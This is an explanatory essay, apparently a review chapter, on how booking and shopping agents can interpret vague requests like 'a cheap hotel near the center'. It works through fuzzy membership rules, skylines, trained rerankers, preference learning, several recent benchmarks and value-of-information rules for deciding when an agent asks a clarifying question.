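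Li, Feng and colleagues (2019) make this argument against hard limits in *Subjective Databases*, and add that more suitable options are lost as the number of conditions grows. For example, if each filter wrongly removes one suitable hotel in ten, independently of the others, then two filters remove 19% of the suitable hotels and five remove 41%. A traveler who adds "quiet", "clean" and "with a good breakfast" may lose many hotels she would have liked.

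Loosening the limits only moves the problem. Raising each by 10% changes 100 euros to 110 and 1 km to 1.1 km, so E, F and G all appear, but a hotel at 111 euros would now narrowly miss the limit.

A filter is the right tool when the user has a real limit, such as an employer's cap on hotel bills. It causes problems when the agent filters by its own guess at what "cheap" means.

### Degrees of "cheap" and "near"

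In 1965 the mathematician and engineer Lotfi Zadeh proposed fuzzy sets as a way to represent words without sharp boundaries. An item can belong to a fuzzy set to any degree from 0 to 1, so a hotel can be cheap to degree 0.64. A membership function gives the degree for each value, such as a price.

A search system can give each hotel a degree from 0 to 1 for "cheap" and another for "near". For example, the degree for "cheap" could be 1 up to 70 euros and fall in a straight line to 0 at 120 euros, which gives (120 − price) / 50 between those prices. The degree for "near" could be 1 up to 0.5 km and fall in a straight line to 0 at 2 km, which gives (2 − distance) / 1.5 in between. To rank the hotels on both words, the system must combine the two degrees. Zadeh's original rule for "and" takes the lower one, and a common alternative multiplies them.

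| Hotel | Cheap | Near | Lower of the two | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| B | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| C | 0.96 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| D | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| E | 0.64 | 0.60 | **0.60** | 0.38 |
| F | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.50 | **0.43** |
| G | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| H | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| I | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| J | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

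Both near misses are considered again, but the top result is E under the minimum rule and F under the product rule. The traveler said nothing that favors either rule, and a programmer may have chosen between them years ago without thinking about hotels.

The minimum rule uses only the lower of a hotel's price and distance scores. F scores 0.50 because of its price, and it would still score 0.50 if it were on the main square. Cutting E's price from 88 to 70 euros would not improve its score, because its distance score would keep it at 0.60. Under the product rule, improving either score raises the result, so the same price cut would raise E from 0.38 to 0.60.

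But the product also gives a repeated condition more weight. If the traveler asks for "a cheap, affordable hotel near the center", a system that treats the two adjectives as separate conditions with the same curve multiplies by the price degree twice. E then scores 0.25 and F scores 0.22, so the extra word changes the booking from F to E. E is a good choice if she repeated herself because price matters a lot to her, but she may just write that way. Under the minimum, repeating a condition has no effect.

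A third option is to average the two degrees. F still comes first, at 0.68, but J scores 0.50 and G only 0.47. J ranks above G because its location is perfect, even though it costs 240 euros and isn't cheap to any degree. Averaging suits requests where more of one quality can make up for less of another, but "cheap and near" seems to require at least some of both.

There may be a better basis for choosing a rule if the degrees are probabilities. Suppose 0.64 means a 64% chance that the traveler would accept E as cheap, and 0.60 means a 60% chance that she would accept it as near. The chance that she would accept both depends on how the two judgments go together:

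- If her standards for price and distance are independent, the product is correct, and F wins.
- If a traveler who is strict about one is also strict about the other, the chance can be as high as the minimum, and E wins.
- If a traveler who is strict about price is relaxed about distance, the chance can be as low as the sum of the two minus 1. That gives E 0.24 and F 0.37, so F wins.

The last case seems plausible for hotels, since people who insist on a low price often expect to stay farther out. But a designer would need data on travelers to know whether it holds.

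The choice of curve affects the result as much as the choice of rule. If "cheap" reached 0 at 110 euros instead of 120, both rules would pick E. If it reached 0 at 135, both would pick F. Someone also has to supply two numbers for a curve, but only one for a filter. A curve falls gradually, but it still reaches 0. H costs 8 euros more than the price at which "cheap" reaches 0, so it scores no better than J.

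### OpineDB, a database of opinions

Li and colleagues built degrees into a working database, OpineDB, to handle words like "clean" and "romantic", which have no column in an ordinary hotel database. They asked 30 people to list seven things they would value in a hotel other than cost, and 69% of the answers were subjective, as these words are.

OpineDB gets its degrees from reviews. It extracts phrases such as "spotlessly clean" or "stained carpet", assigns each to the closest point on a scale from "very clean" to "very dirty", and counts the phrases at each point for every hotel. A statistical model trained on about 1,000 examples then converts the counts into a degree between 0 and 1. If a hotel has 20 phrases for "very clean", ten for "average" and one for "dirty", "really clean rooms" might be true of it to degree 0.95. A hotel with ten phrases for "average" and ten for "dirty" might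 get 0.2.

To combine two degrees, x and y, OpineDB multiplies them for "and" and uses 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y) for "or", which is high if either degree is high. One sample query is for a London hotel under 150 euros that has really clean rooms and is a romantic getaway. OpineDB has no scale for "romantic getaway", so it searches the reviews for the phrase, finds that it often appears alongside exceptional service or luxurious bathrooms, and substitutes those two conditions, joined by "or". If a hotel at 140 euros has a degree of 0.9 for cleanliness, 0.6 for service and 0.5 for bathrooms, the "or" gives 0.8 and the whole query gives 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

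If the same hotel charged 155 euros, it would score 0, because OpineDB treats any condition on a factual column, such as price, as either true or false. So the system that Li and colleagues built to avoid hard limits still applies one to price. For subjective questions about factual data, they suggest that a chart or map is often enough to let users judge for themselves. That is sensible for a website, but when an agent books a room overnight, no user is there to look at the chart.

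With a limit of 100 euros, hotels A to F on the list would all pass, and their prices would no longer affect the ranking. If "near" were the only other condition, F would rank first, even if its price rose from 95 to 99 euros and E's fell to 60.

Substitution can also produce very poor matches. When the system searched restaurant reviews for a scale to represent "close to public transportation", it ranked the phrase "great place" first. Reviewers may well like restaurants near a station, but many great places are far from one. An agent can judge distance better with a map.

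In tests with over half a million Booking.com reviews, OpineDB's top ten hotels met 80 to 84% as many query conditions as the best possible top ten, with higher-ranked hotels counting more. Sorting London hotels by price reached 65 to 68%. Sorting by the two Booking.com ratings that worked best for each query, chosen with hindsight, reached 76 to 78% in London and 71 to 73% in Amsterdam. For restaurants, OpineDB's advantage was smaller, and it disappeared on the simplest queries.

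These figures probably overstate how well OpineDB performs, because the labelers decided whether a hotel satisfied a condition by looking at the same phrase counts that the system used for its ranking. The researchers checked 40 of the labels against the original reviews and found 38 well supported, which gives some reassurance about the labels, but the sample is small.

### Removing only what is clearly worse

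In 2001 the database researchers Stephan Börzsönyi, Donald Kossmann and Konrad Stocker proposed a method that needs no threshold. Their example was a vacationer looking for a hotel that is cheap and close to the beach. One hotel dominates another if it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. The method returns the hotels that no other hotel dominates, which are called the skyline.

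On the list of ten, C costs less than D and is more central, so D is excluded. F likewise dominates G. The other eight remain because, for each of them, every cheaper hotel is farther from the center. So the skyline includes J, which nobody would call cheap, and A, which nobody would call near.

The skyline removes so little here because prices rise toward the center. If price and distance were unrelated, about three hotels out of ten would remain on average. The skyline removes fewer hotels as attributes are added. With a third unrelated attribute, such as guest rating, about five out of ten would remain. On the actual list, G would return if its rating were better than F's.

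If the traveler cares only about a lower price and a shorter distance, the best hotel for her is always in the skyline, however she weighs the two. An agent can therefore discard D and G before it knows what she means by "cheap". The assumption fails for a traveler who distrusts very low prices or wants to sleep away from the noise of the center. Discarding a hotel is also safe only while the hotel that dominates it has a room. If F sells out, G is a good choice again.

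To choose one of the eight hotels, an agent could treat each kilometer from the center as a fixed number of extra euros. It would add those euros to each hotel's price and book the hotel with the lowest total.

| Value of being 1 km closer (euros) | Hotel with the lowest total |
|---|---|
| Less than 4.62 | A |
| 4.62 to 6.15 | B |
| 6.15 to 19.17 | C |
| 19.17 to 110 | F |
| 110 to 370 | H |
| 370 to 750 | I |
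| More than 750 | J |

The table has a wide range for F, so an agent that knows only roughly what a kilometer is worth to the traveler could still book with some confidence. E never appears in the table because no fixed value per kilometer gives it the lowest total. It comes closest at 19.17 euros per kilometer, where its total is 67 cents higher than those of C and F. E is a compromise between those two hotels, and adding up costs at a fixed rate favors the hotels on either side of it. A traveler who wants something fairly cheap and fairly near might still reasonably prefer E, which the minimum rule selects.

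### "Cheaper than this one"

Comparatives such as "cheaper" also avoid the threshold, because the user doesn't have to say what price counts as cheap. In 1997 Robin Burke, Kristian Hammond and Benjamin Young described a family of programs, called FindMe systems, that let people search by criticizing an example. In one that recommended Chicago restaurants, a user who liked a suggestion but found it too expensive could click a button for something cheaper, and the program looked for similar restaurants that cost less. Researchers now call this method critiquing.

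Suppose an agent shows the traveler hotel H, at 128 euros, and she asks for something cheaper. Seven hotels qualify. If the agent picks the one closest in price, it offers G, at 110 euros. G is a poor suggestion because F is both cheaper and more central. The agent would avoid this mistake if it removed dominated hotels first.

If she keeps asking for something cheaper, the agent moves from F to E to C. Her hotel is now 1.9 km from the center instead of 0.4, though she never said she cared less about location. "Cheaper" specifies only the direction of the price change, and everything else depends on how the program measures similarity. An agent can limit the distance at every step, but to do so it still needs a threshold for "near".

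Critiquing also requires the traveler to respond. Showing her H in order to hear "cheaper" is in effect asking her a question, so it doesn't help an agent that has to book without her.

### Rankers that learn from examples

Large shopping sites now usually rank products with trained models. A fast search first collects candidates, then a slower model called a reranker scores each one against the query. The reranker learns from examples which products should come first, so any standard for "cheap" is in its weights rather than in a written threshold or combining rule.

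Xue, Liu and Hu (2026), in *ZOOWORK-SHOPRANKER*, trained rerankers on pairs of products, using language models' judgments of which one better suited the query. They also built 1,302 pairs to test how rerankers treat a stated budget. In 853 pairs, one product was within the budget and the other was over it. In the other 449, both were within the budget and the more expensive product was the better match. A model that always prefers the cheaper product would get every pair in the first group right and every pair in the second wrong, so the second group helps detect that shortcut.

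The hotels show why both groups are necessary. With a limit of 150 euros, a ranker that has learned to always favour lower prices correctly puts H ahead of I. With a limit of 200 euros, both are affordable and I is slightly more central, but the ranker still puts H first because the limit doesn't affect its ranking.

Two widely used open rerankers chose the product within the budget in only 35% and 32% of the pairs in the first group, below the 50% expected by chance. The newly trained rerankers erred in the opposite direction, favoring cheap products too strongly. A small model trained on the budget rule got 95% of all the pairs right, more than any of the larger general models. Xue and colleagues conclude that training on general preferences changes a model's price bias but doesn't teach it to stay within a budget.

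On real shopping queries that named a price limit, however, one of the new rerankers agreed with the judges 98% of the time. That figure alone doesn't show that the reranker was applying the price limits. It could have reached 98% largely by favoring cheaper products, because when a shopper names a limit, the cheaper of two similar products is usually the safer choice. Across all pairs with different prices, the judges chose the cheaper product 59% of the time.

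This provides little evidence about how models interpret "affordable". The word appears in one of the budget queries, for an affordable black hoodie under $40, where the options cost $34.99 and $90. But the correct answer depends only on the $40 limit, so a model could ignore "affordable" and still choose correctly.

A program can find the "cheapest" hotel by sorting the list by price, but the list has no column for "best". In *Hint-Augmented Re-ranking*, Amazon researchers Zhu, Vedula and Malmasi (2025) studied queries such as "best balloons for birthday parties", in which shoppers who don't know much about a product leave the criteria to the search engine. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet translate "best" into hints for each query, including the features that matter for the product, reputable brands and rewritten queries without the superlative. They then trained small rerankers with and without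 the hints, on a dataset of 21,407 queries that another Claude model had written.

With hints, the larger of the two rerankers placed a correct product first for 64% of queries, up from 58%. The smaller one improved from 52% to 57%. Language models also judged which products were correct, but the pattern held when the judge was a model from a different company. Ten expert annotators compared the larger reranker's results with and without hints for 153 queries, without knowing which were which. They preferred the results with hints for 51 queries and those without for 27, and called the other 75 a tie.

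The same approach might work for "cheap", with the normal room price as the hint. This is a guess, since Zhu and colleagues tested superlatives, but the approach would address a weakness of many rerankers. The models in both studies that score one product at a time don't receive the rest of the list. Whether such a model treats 95 euros as cheap depends only on its training and hotel F's listing. A change in J's price can't distort the result, as it can with a rule based on the mean, but the model also can't take into account that five of the ten hotels available that night cost less than F.

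## Learning what "cheap" means for one user

A price curve or a trained ranker treats all travelers alike. An agent that has booked for a traveler before has better evidence of what she means by "cheap", because it can compare the rooms she took with the rooms she turned down.

### A threshold from four decisions

Suppose the traveler has booked rooms at 70, 85 and 92 euros and turned down one at 120. If she books a room exactly when she considers it cheap, her threshold θ lies in a bracket:

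92 ≤ θ < 120

Only the most expensive room she took, at 92 euros, and the cheapest one she refused, at 120, affect the estimate. The bookings at 70 and 85 add no information, since anyone who considers 92 euros cheap also considers lower prices cheap. If her threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 92 and 120 euros, the chance that hotel F counts as cheap at 95 euros is (120 − 95) / (120 − 92), or 0.89. For hotel G, at 110 euros, it is 10/28, or 0.36.

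She may have taken the 92-euro room because nothing cheaper was available, and refused the 120-euro one because of its reviews. A method that allows for such cases assumes that one decision in ten goes against her threshold. Suppose θ is at first equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 150 euros. Each booking then multiplies the probability of every threshold at or above the room's price by 0.9, and of every lower threshold by 0.1. A refusal swaps the two factors.

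| Threshold (euros) | Probability before | Weight from the four decisions | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 70 | 0.20 | 0.0009 | 0.001 |
| 70 to 85 | 0.15 | 0.0081 | 0.006 |
| 85 to 92 | 0.07 | 0.0729 | 0.024 |
| 92 to 120 | 0.28 | 0.6561 | 0.866 |
| 120 to 150 | 0.30 | 0.0729 | 0.103 |

Each entry in the last column is the product of the two entries before it, divided by the sum of those products. F now has a 0.88 chance of counting as cheap and G has 0.41, close to the earlier figures. The forgiving method is more useful when she contradicts herself. If she next books a room at 125 euros, no threshold fits all five decisions, so the strict bracket is empty. With the forgiving method, the chance that her threshold is at least 125 euros rises from 9% to 46%.

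Neither method helps an agent that always makes the safe choice. If it only books rooms below 92 euros, it never narrows the bracket, and every booking looks like a success even if she would gladly have paid 110 euros for a better location.

### Another city, a business trip, a gift

Suppose all four decisions concerned a city where rooms normally cost 130 euros, and the traveler now wants a cheap hotel in a city where they normally cost 200. If "cheap" means an amount she is comfortable spending, the bracket is still 92 to 120 euros. If it means well below the local price, the bracket scales with that price. Ninety-two euros is 71% of 130 and 120 is 92% of it, so the new bracket runs from 142 to 185 euros. The two brackets don't overlap, and to learn from her decisions which is right, the agent would need decisions from at least two cities with different price levels.

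On a business trip, her employer's limit may replace her own. The agent can also mistake a business expense for a personal one. If it doesn't know that she once charged a 160-euro room to expenses, it will conclude that she is less careful with her own money than she is. Gifts are even harder to judge, because someone who wants a cheap hotel for her parents' anniversary may hope to save money without their noticing. A very low price could then be worse than one slightly above her usual limit.

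*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of this kind of failure. An agent learns that Kate's favorite drink is Coke and brings her one when she is sleepy, but she prefers tea then. Because the agent already has a note about drinks, it doesn't ask. An agent that stores "her limit is 106 euros" could make the same mistake. It would do better to store each decision together with the city's normal price that night, who paid, who stayed in the room and what else was available.

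### Soft attributes

Before language models could shop, researchers on recommender systems studied how people differ in what they mean by a word, mostly using films. *On Interpretation and Measurement of Soft Attributes for Recommendation* (Balog, Radlinski and Karatzoglou, 2021) defines a soft attribute as a property, such as "violent" or "predictable", that people cannot all verify and agree on, but that one item can have more of than another. People differ in their "norms, expectations, and thresholds" for such words, and the yes-or-no tags that many film sites collect hide these differences. Two films may both be tagged "violent" although one is far more violent.

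Tests built from tags are also lenient. In one test set, Balog and colleagues counted a film as a positive example if at least 15% of the people who had tagged it used the tag in question, and as a negative example if nobody had. Films in between, where borderline cases would be, counted as neither. This test set did not show improvements in ranking that a second one did.

For the second set, they collected attributes that people had mentioned in real conversations about films, and asked crowd workers to compare films with one another. Each worker's answers gave a personal, partial ordering. To score a program's ranking against such an ordering, the researchers built on a standard measure:

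(pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / (all such pairs)

If a program and a traveler rank three hotels by quietness and agree on two of the three pairs, the score is (2 − 1) / 3, or 0.33. Balog and colleagues also measured how much people agreed with each other on each attribute. Ranking programs did significantly better on attributes with high agreement.

"Cheap" is an odd case by this standard. Everyone who can read the prices will agree on the order of the ten hotels, but people differ in where they set the threshold for "cheap". Relative judgments leave out that threshold, so the method suits "quiet" or "charming" better.

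Göpfert, Haig and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Personalized Semantics for Soft Attributes in Recommender Systems*, separated the two kinds of disagreement. They started with a common type of recommender that uses past ratings to learn a list of numbers for every film and every user. It predicts a user's rating of a film by multiplying their two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The numbers have no meanings assigned in advance. The researchers used a small set of tags to look for a direction in this space of numbers that corresponds to a word such as "violent". A film's position along that direction measures how violent it is.

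Users can differ in degree, agreeing about which films are more violent but not about how much violence makes a film "violent". Their meanings then lie at different points along the same direction. Users can also differ in sense, as when one uses "funny" for slapstick and another for dry wit, and each sense then has its own direction. Göpfert and colleagues developed ways to distinguish these cases and to link each user to a sense. In tests on artificial data and real film ratings, the directions captured individual users' meanings and improved recommendations when users asked for changes to a suggested film.

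When travelers disagree about what is "cheap", they mostly disagree about how low the price must be. With "near", they can also mean different kinds of distance, since a hotel across a footbridge from the center may be nearer than another on foot but farther by car.

### Agents that keep notes

Newer agents store what they learn about a user as short written notes, which they can use from the first purchase without ratings from thousands of other people. Before acting, Liang and colleagues' agent looks for a relevant note and asks the user a question if it finds none. If the user corrects it afterward, the agent rewrites the note.

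They tested the loop on shopping tasks with 20 simulated users. The agent, built on GPT-4o, had to pick one of three products or buy nothing, so guessing would succeed about 25% of the time. After learning, it took a test without help from the user. The researchers then changed every user's preferences and repeated the learning and the test.

| Agent | Success with original preferences | Success with changed preferences |
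|---|---|---|
| No memory | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions before acting only | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections after acting only | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Both | 41.3% | 70.3% |

Oddly, the agents with memory did much better after the change. The agent without memory scored the same on both tests, so the second wasn't easier in general, but the others had practiced twice as much by then. In a separate set of household tasks, the agent that could only ask questions fell from 54% to 36% after the change, below the agent with no memory. Once it had written confident notes, it stopped asking and kept acting on preferences the user no longer had.

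Corrections are therefore valuable, but they would teach an agent less about "cheap" than about these products. Liang and colleagues prove that an agent makes at most one mistake per change if it learns from its first error after each change and its memory leaves no doubt about what to do. They assume that a correction reveals the right choice, as "I prefer tea" does, but "too expensive" only lowers the top of the bracket. Even if the agent could always offer a room at the midpoint, it would need three more decisions to shrink a 28-euro bracket to 3.5 euros, and for most people that means three more trips. Travelers also have less reason to complain about a room that was cheaper than necessary, so the agent would hear mostly about rooms that were too expensive.

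Each product in this test had three fixed features and no price. For a television, the features were its operating system, screen technology and type of stand. The simulated users preferred, accepted or disliked particular values of these features.

Yu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Shopping Companion*, did include prices. They wrote 1,000 tasks around nearly 1.3 million products from the online retailer Lazada and hid each user's preferences in a long history of chats about other things. Half of the tasks involved finding a single product, and the other half involved finding several products within a budget and the terms of a voucher. GPT-5 succeeded on 75% of the single-product tasks and 54% of the multi-product tasks. The researchers also trained a much smaller model for these tasks, which raised its overall success rate from 25% to 63.5%, just below GPT-5's 64.5%.

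When Yu and colleagues gave GPT-5 the relevant chats, its overall success rate rose to 79%, so finding the preferences was only part of the problem. In 27 of the 69 failures they examined, the agent had claimed without checking that a product had some feature, and in seven it had made up a preference. A made-up preference such as "she likes budget hotels" could do lasting harm if the agent saved it. But the benchmark gave budgets as exact numbers, and the remembered preferences were about product features, so the agents never had to work out what a user meant by "cheap".

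In Liu, Zhu and colleagues' *PERMA* (2026), preferences emerge gradually and sometimes change over about 800 events in the lives of ten simulated users. The best model, given the whole history in its prompt, correctly answered 88% of multiple-choice questions about a single area of life. Other agents, all using GPT-4o-mini, retrieved parts of the history through a memory or search system and replied freely. Their first reply satisfied a simulated user in only 46% to 55% of single-area tasks, and one round of feedback raised this to between 78% and 83%. When a task involved several areas, such as booking a flight and a hotel for a trip, the first reply succeeded only 20% to 33% of the time.

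*PERMA* comes closest to the hotel example. One user wants a hotel in Rome and has previously asked for something "in the city center or near cultural landmarks" with four or five stars. The memory systems store these words as text without interpreting them, so the agent still has to decide how close counts as "near", and the scoring doesn't check whether that distance suits the user.

So none of these three benchmarks tests whether an agent can learn a personal threshold. A suitable test would give each simulated user a hidden price limit that varies with the city and the purpose of the trip, then check whether the agent's bookings approach that limit. Newer, more capable models may well retain fixed preferences better than the models in these studies, but that would not show how they handle "cheap".

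### Before the traveler has a standard

Estimating a threshold from past choices makes sense only if the traveler had one when she chose. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue in *Beyond expert users* that shoppers often form their preferences while shopping. Someone buying her first hiking boots can't say how deep the grooves in the sole should be if she has never heard that the depth matters.

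The CoPref model divides a product's features into three groups, named with terms from economics. A buyer can state her preference on a "search" feature as soon as someone asks. She needs to see examples before she can state one on an "experience" feature, and she needs an explanation for a "credence" feature. The same feature can belong to different groups for different buyers. At each point in a conversation, the simulated buyer knows only some of her preferences, and the agent adds to them by asking, showing examples or explaining.

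In a small study, 25 people imagined shopping for a sweater and answered questions about ten features, including price. They could state a preference, say they didn't care, or ask for examples or an explanation. Every participant asked for help with at least one feature. People stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. Gender was the only feature that everyone treated the same way, so at least one person wanted help before naming a price.

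Saracay and colleagues then built a benchmark, CoShop, with 300 simulated shoppers for clothes, films and books. An agent had up to five turns of conversation before it recommended five items, and the shopper chose one using only the preferences she had formed by then. None of the five models tested led shoppers to the right item more than 56% of the time in any of the three areas. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item in 94% of cases when it received every preference at the start, but after a conversation the shopper chose the right item in only 28% of cases. The agents asked many questions and showed examples, but they hardly ever explained anything.

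Two models were given shoppers' past purchases or ratings, which the booking-history method depends on, but showed no sign of benefiting. On clothes, their success rates fell from 26% to 18% and from 42% to 34%, though with about 100 shoppers per test, drops of that size could be due to chance. The shoppers also formed fewer preferences when the agent had their history. This may be because the agents relied on the history and explored less, as Liang and colleagues' agent did once it had notes.

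The benchmark is weaker evidence about price. Saracay and colleagues introduce price as a typical search feature, yet they label it that way for only 14 of the 100 clothes shoppers, and label it "experience" for 60 and "credence" for 26. They assigned these labels without asking the shoppers, by comparing how often a person bought items in a price band with how common that band was in the catalog. Someone who buys at all prices could be labeled "experience" simply because she doesn't care much about price. When price comes up in the conversations, it is a cap such as "at most 20 dollars", so again no agent has to interpret "cheap".

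CoPref also doesn't go as far as the objection, because every simulated shopper has a target item from the start, and its features fix her preferences before she knows about them. Once she discovers her standard, it never changes. A real traveler who has never booked a room in a city may not have a standard yet. Her first few choices may create one, and the prices she happens to see will influence it, as range-frequency theory predicts.

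This is a problem for an agent that learns from early choices, because it also chooses which rooms she sees. Suppose it shows her only rooms below 95 euros on her first three trips. She books at 70, 85 and 92, and the 120-euro room on the fourth trip looks expensive next to them. The agent's bracket then partly reflects which rooms it chose to show her. The agent can reduce the effect by recording which rooms it showed her, giving later decisions more weight than the first few, and sometimes including a room from outside the bracket.

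Explanations can also change what she counts as cheap. Hotel D costs 79 euros and is 2.4 km from the center. If she would take a taxi to the center and back at 12 euros each way, D costs her 103 euros in total, more than F at 95. Once she hears this, she may stop judging hotels by room price alone, and her earlier bookings would then be a poor guide to what she wants. In CoShop, replacing GPT-4.1-mini's descriptions of items with complete ones raised its average success from 36% to 46%, which suggests agents could help buyers considerably just by telling them more about each option.

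## When an agent should ask and when it should choose

Even when an agent knows a traveler well, several price limits for "cheap" remain plausible. The agent can book a hotel that does reasonably well under all of them, or it can ask her. Decision theorists worked out how to make this kind of choice in the 1960s. Apart from any legal duty to seek clarification, an agent should ask when the answer would improve its decision enough to outweigh the trouble of answering.

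### What an answer is worth

The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from learning an answer before deciding. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to agents built on language models. In their formulas, b(θ) is the probability that the agent gives to each possible state θ of the user. For a cheap hotel, θ can be the highest price the traveler would call cheap. U(θ, a) measures how well an action a, such as booking hotel E, suits a user in state θ. If the agent acts at once, the best it can expect is

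V(b) = max_a Σ_θ b(θ) · U(θ, a)

If it first asks a question q and hears the answer y, its probabilities change to b_y, and it chooses the best action again. It doesn't know the answer in advance, so it averages over the possible ones:

V_post(b, q) = Σ_y p(y | q, b) · V(b_y)

The question is worth the difference:

VoI(q) = V_post(b, q) − V(b)

The agent asks the question with the highest VoI(q) − c, where c is the burden that answering places on the user. When this difference is zero or less for every question, the agent stops asking and acts.

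Suppose the traveler's limit for "cheap" is 100, 90 or 75 euros, and the agent is choosing among hotels C (72 euros, 1.9 km from the center), E (88 euros, 1.1 km) and F (95 euros, 0.7 km). The table shows how satisfied she would be with each, out of 10.

| Her limit (euros) | Probability | C | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| 90 | 0.3 | 7 | 10 | 4 |
| 75 | 0.2 | 10 | 4 | 1 |
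| Expected score | | 7.1 | 7.8 | 6.4 |

If the agent doesn't ask, it should book E, which has an expected score of 7.8. If she tells it her limit, it can always book the hotel that scores 10. Asking therefore raises the expected score by 2.2 points, and the agent should ask if she would give up less than that to avoid answering.

Without an answer from her, E is the best choice, although there is only a 30% chance that she would like it most. Choosing F because her limit is most likely 100 euros would be a mistake. F has the lowest expected score because it suits her badly if her limit is 90 or 75.

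The value of the question also depends on how bad a wrong booking would be. Suppose free cancellation halves every shortfall from 10, because she will sometimes notice a bad choice in time to change it. E's expected shortfall drops from 2.2 to 1.1, and so does the value of the question. If having to answer is as bad for her as losing 1.5 points, the agent should ask before booking a non-refundable room but not a refundable one. For a thirty-night stay, the shortfall could be thirty times as large, while the question takes no longer to answer.

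Asking what "cheap" means is sometimes pointless, because no answer would change the booking. Suppose her limit is 100, 110 or 125 euros, and she wants the most central hotel within it. The agent can book F without knowing which limit is right, because G costs more than F and is farther out, and H, at 128 euros, is over all three limits.

### Why low confidence is not reason enough

Many agents follow a simpler rule and ask whenever their confidence is below a fixed level. Dong and colleagues illustrate the problem with this rule using two guessing games in which each question reduced the score by 0.05 points. Naming the right animal in one game earned 1 point, and naming the right disease in the other earned 10.

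In the animal game, the agent had the right answer, an alpaca, after eight questions, but its confidence was only 55%. A rule requiring 90% confidence would have led to nine more questions and the same answer. In the medical game, confidence reached 90% after nine questions, but the leading diagnosis was wrong. Another question was still worth 0.70 points, far more than the penalty for asking it, so the agent that calculated the value of information continued and found the right disease four questions later. These examples are hand-picked, but the hotel example shows the same weakness in confidence rules. The agent gives F a 50% chance of being the best hotel whether or not the room is refundable, so a confidence rule treats the two bookings alike.

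A still simpler rule is to ask about every subjective word. *MAC* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) describes a booking assistant whose list of reasons to ask includes terms like "a nice place". It was tested on MultiWOZ, the collection of tourist conversations, with a language model playing the tourist. Allowing questions raised the average success rate from 53.7% to 58.4% and shortened conversations from 6.5 turns to 4.9, so asking can save the user time. But the assistant also asked about missing details such as group size, so the results don't show whether the questions about vague words helped.

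A single confidence figure also mixes two kinds of doubt. An agent may be unsure because several hotels look equally good, or because it doesn't know what the traveler means by "cheap". In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) had models report the two separately. At each step, the model rated its confidence in its next action and scored how incomplete the request was from 0 to 1. If the incompleteness score was 0.5 or more, the model had to ask for clarification.

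In the shopping test, Matsnev removed words such as "black" and "leather" from half of the requests but kept the price limits. The F1 score is high only if an agent asks about most of the incomplete requests and rarely about the complete ones. The average score over five models was 0.18 with a single confidence figure and 0.46 with the separate ratings. With the separate ratings, GLM-4.7 scored 0.76, but GPT-5.1 scored only 0.15 because it asked about roughly one incomplete request in ten. The best cut-off for DeepSeek-v3.2 was 0.5 in the shopping test and 0.75 in a test with household tasks. Across all the benchmarks, the models' average success rate was 27.0% with the separate ratings and 28.6% with the simplest method, so the ratings may have distracted the models a little.

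A rating of how incomplete the request is can help an agent estimate the spread of possible limits, but the agent still has to do the rest of the calculation. A traveler whose limit might be 100, 110 or 125 euros has made a vague request, and Matsnev's rule could easily lead the agent to ask her a question whose answer wouldn't change the booking.

### How well agents choose their questions

Dong and colleagues tested the value-of-information rule with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in four domains: guessing an animal, diagnosing a disease, recommending a flight and shopping online. The language model did every part of the calculation. It wrote the candidate questions, estimated the probabilities, predicted how each possible user would answer, and then re-estimated the probabilities. It used only yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions to keep the number of possible answers small.

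The researchers compared the value-of-information agent with agents that never asked, asked a fixed number of questions, asked when they judged it necessary, or asked until they reached a set confidence. They report that it matched or beat the best of these other agents in 18 of 20 conditions. This is a good result because they chose the other agents' settings with hindsight, while the value-of-information agent had no such settings to tune.

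Their full tables are somewhat less favorable. In the 12 main comparisons, the agent fell slightly behind the best rival three times. In a separate test of the guessing games with Gemini, the cost of a question mattered a great deal:

| Cost of a question | Value-of-information agent | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
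| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

In the last row, the best rival asked no questions. If its probabilities are accurate, an agent that follows the rule should on average do at least as well as one that never asks, because it asks only when the expected gain is positive. The negative score therefore suggests that the model overestimated how much its questions would help.

In the shopping domain, Dong and colleagues deleted details from requests, so that a request for a red Adidas T-shirt in medium became a request for a T-shirt. GPT-4.1's purchases scored 0.54 out of 1 without questions and 0.61 when it asked an average of 1.7 questions. A penalty of 0.05 per question reduced the second score to 0.52, slightly below the score without questions.

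The task doesn't test vague words, and asking about them may tend to be less useful than asking about a missing color or size. An agent unsure what "cheap" means can often reduce the damage from guessing by booking a compromise like E, but it has no such compromise when it doesn't know whether a shopper wants red or blue.

An agent must also recognize which missing facts would change its decision. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, tested this with 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and assigning nurses. A simulated person knew several facts that were missing from the agent's records, and a program worked out which of them would change the best plan. For many of the facts that would, the researchers added a "twin", a fact of the same form that made no difference. In one task, for example, the best plan depended on whether the first vehicle had to be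 back by 10:00, but not on whether the second had to be back by 10:40.

One task, about blending candy ingredients, resembles the hotel case. A change in the price of glucose syrup lowered the profit but not the best blend, so an agent had no reason to ask about it, whereas a change in the price of maltose altered the best blend. Similarly, a traveler's limit for "cheap" may affect how pleased she is with F without affecting whether F is the best booking.

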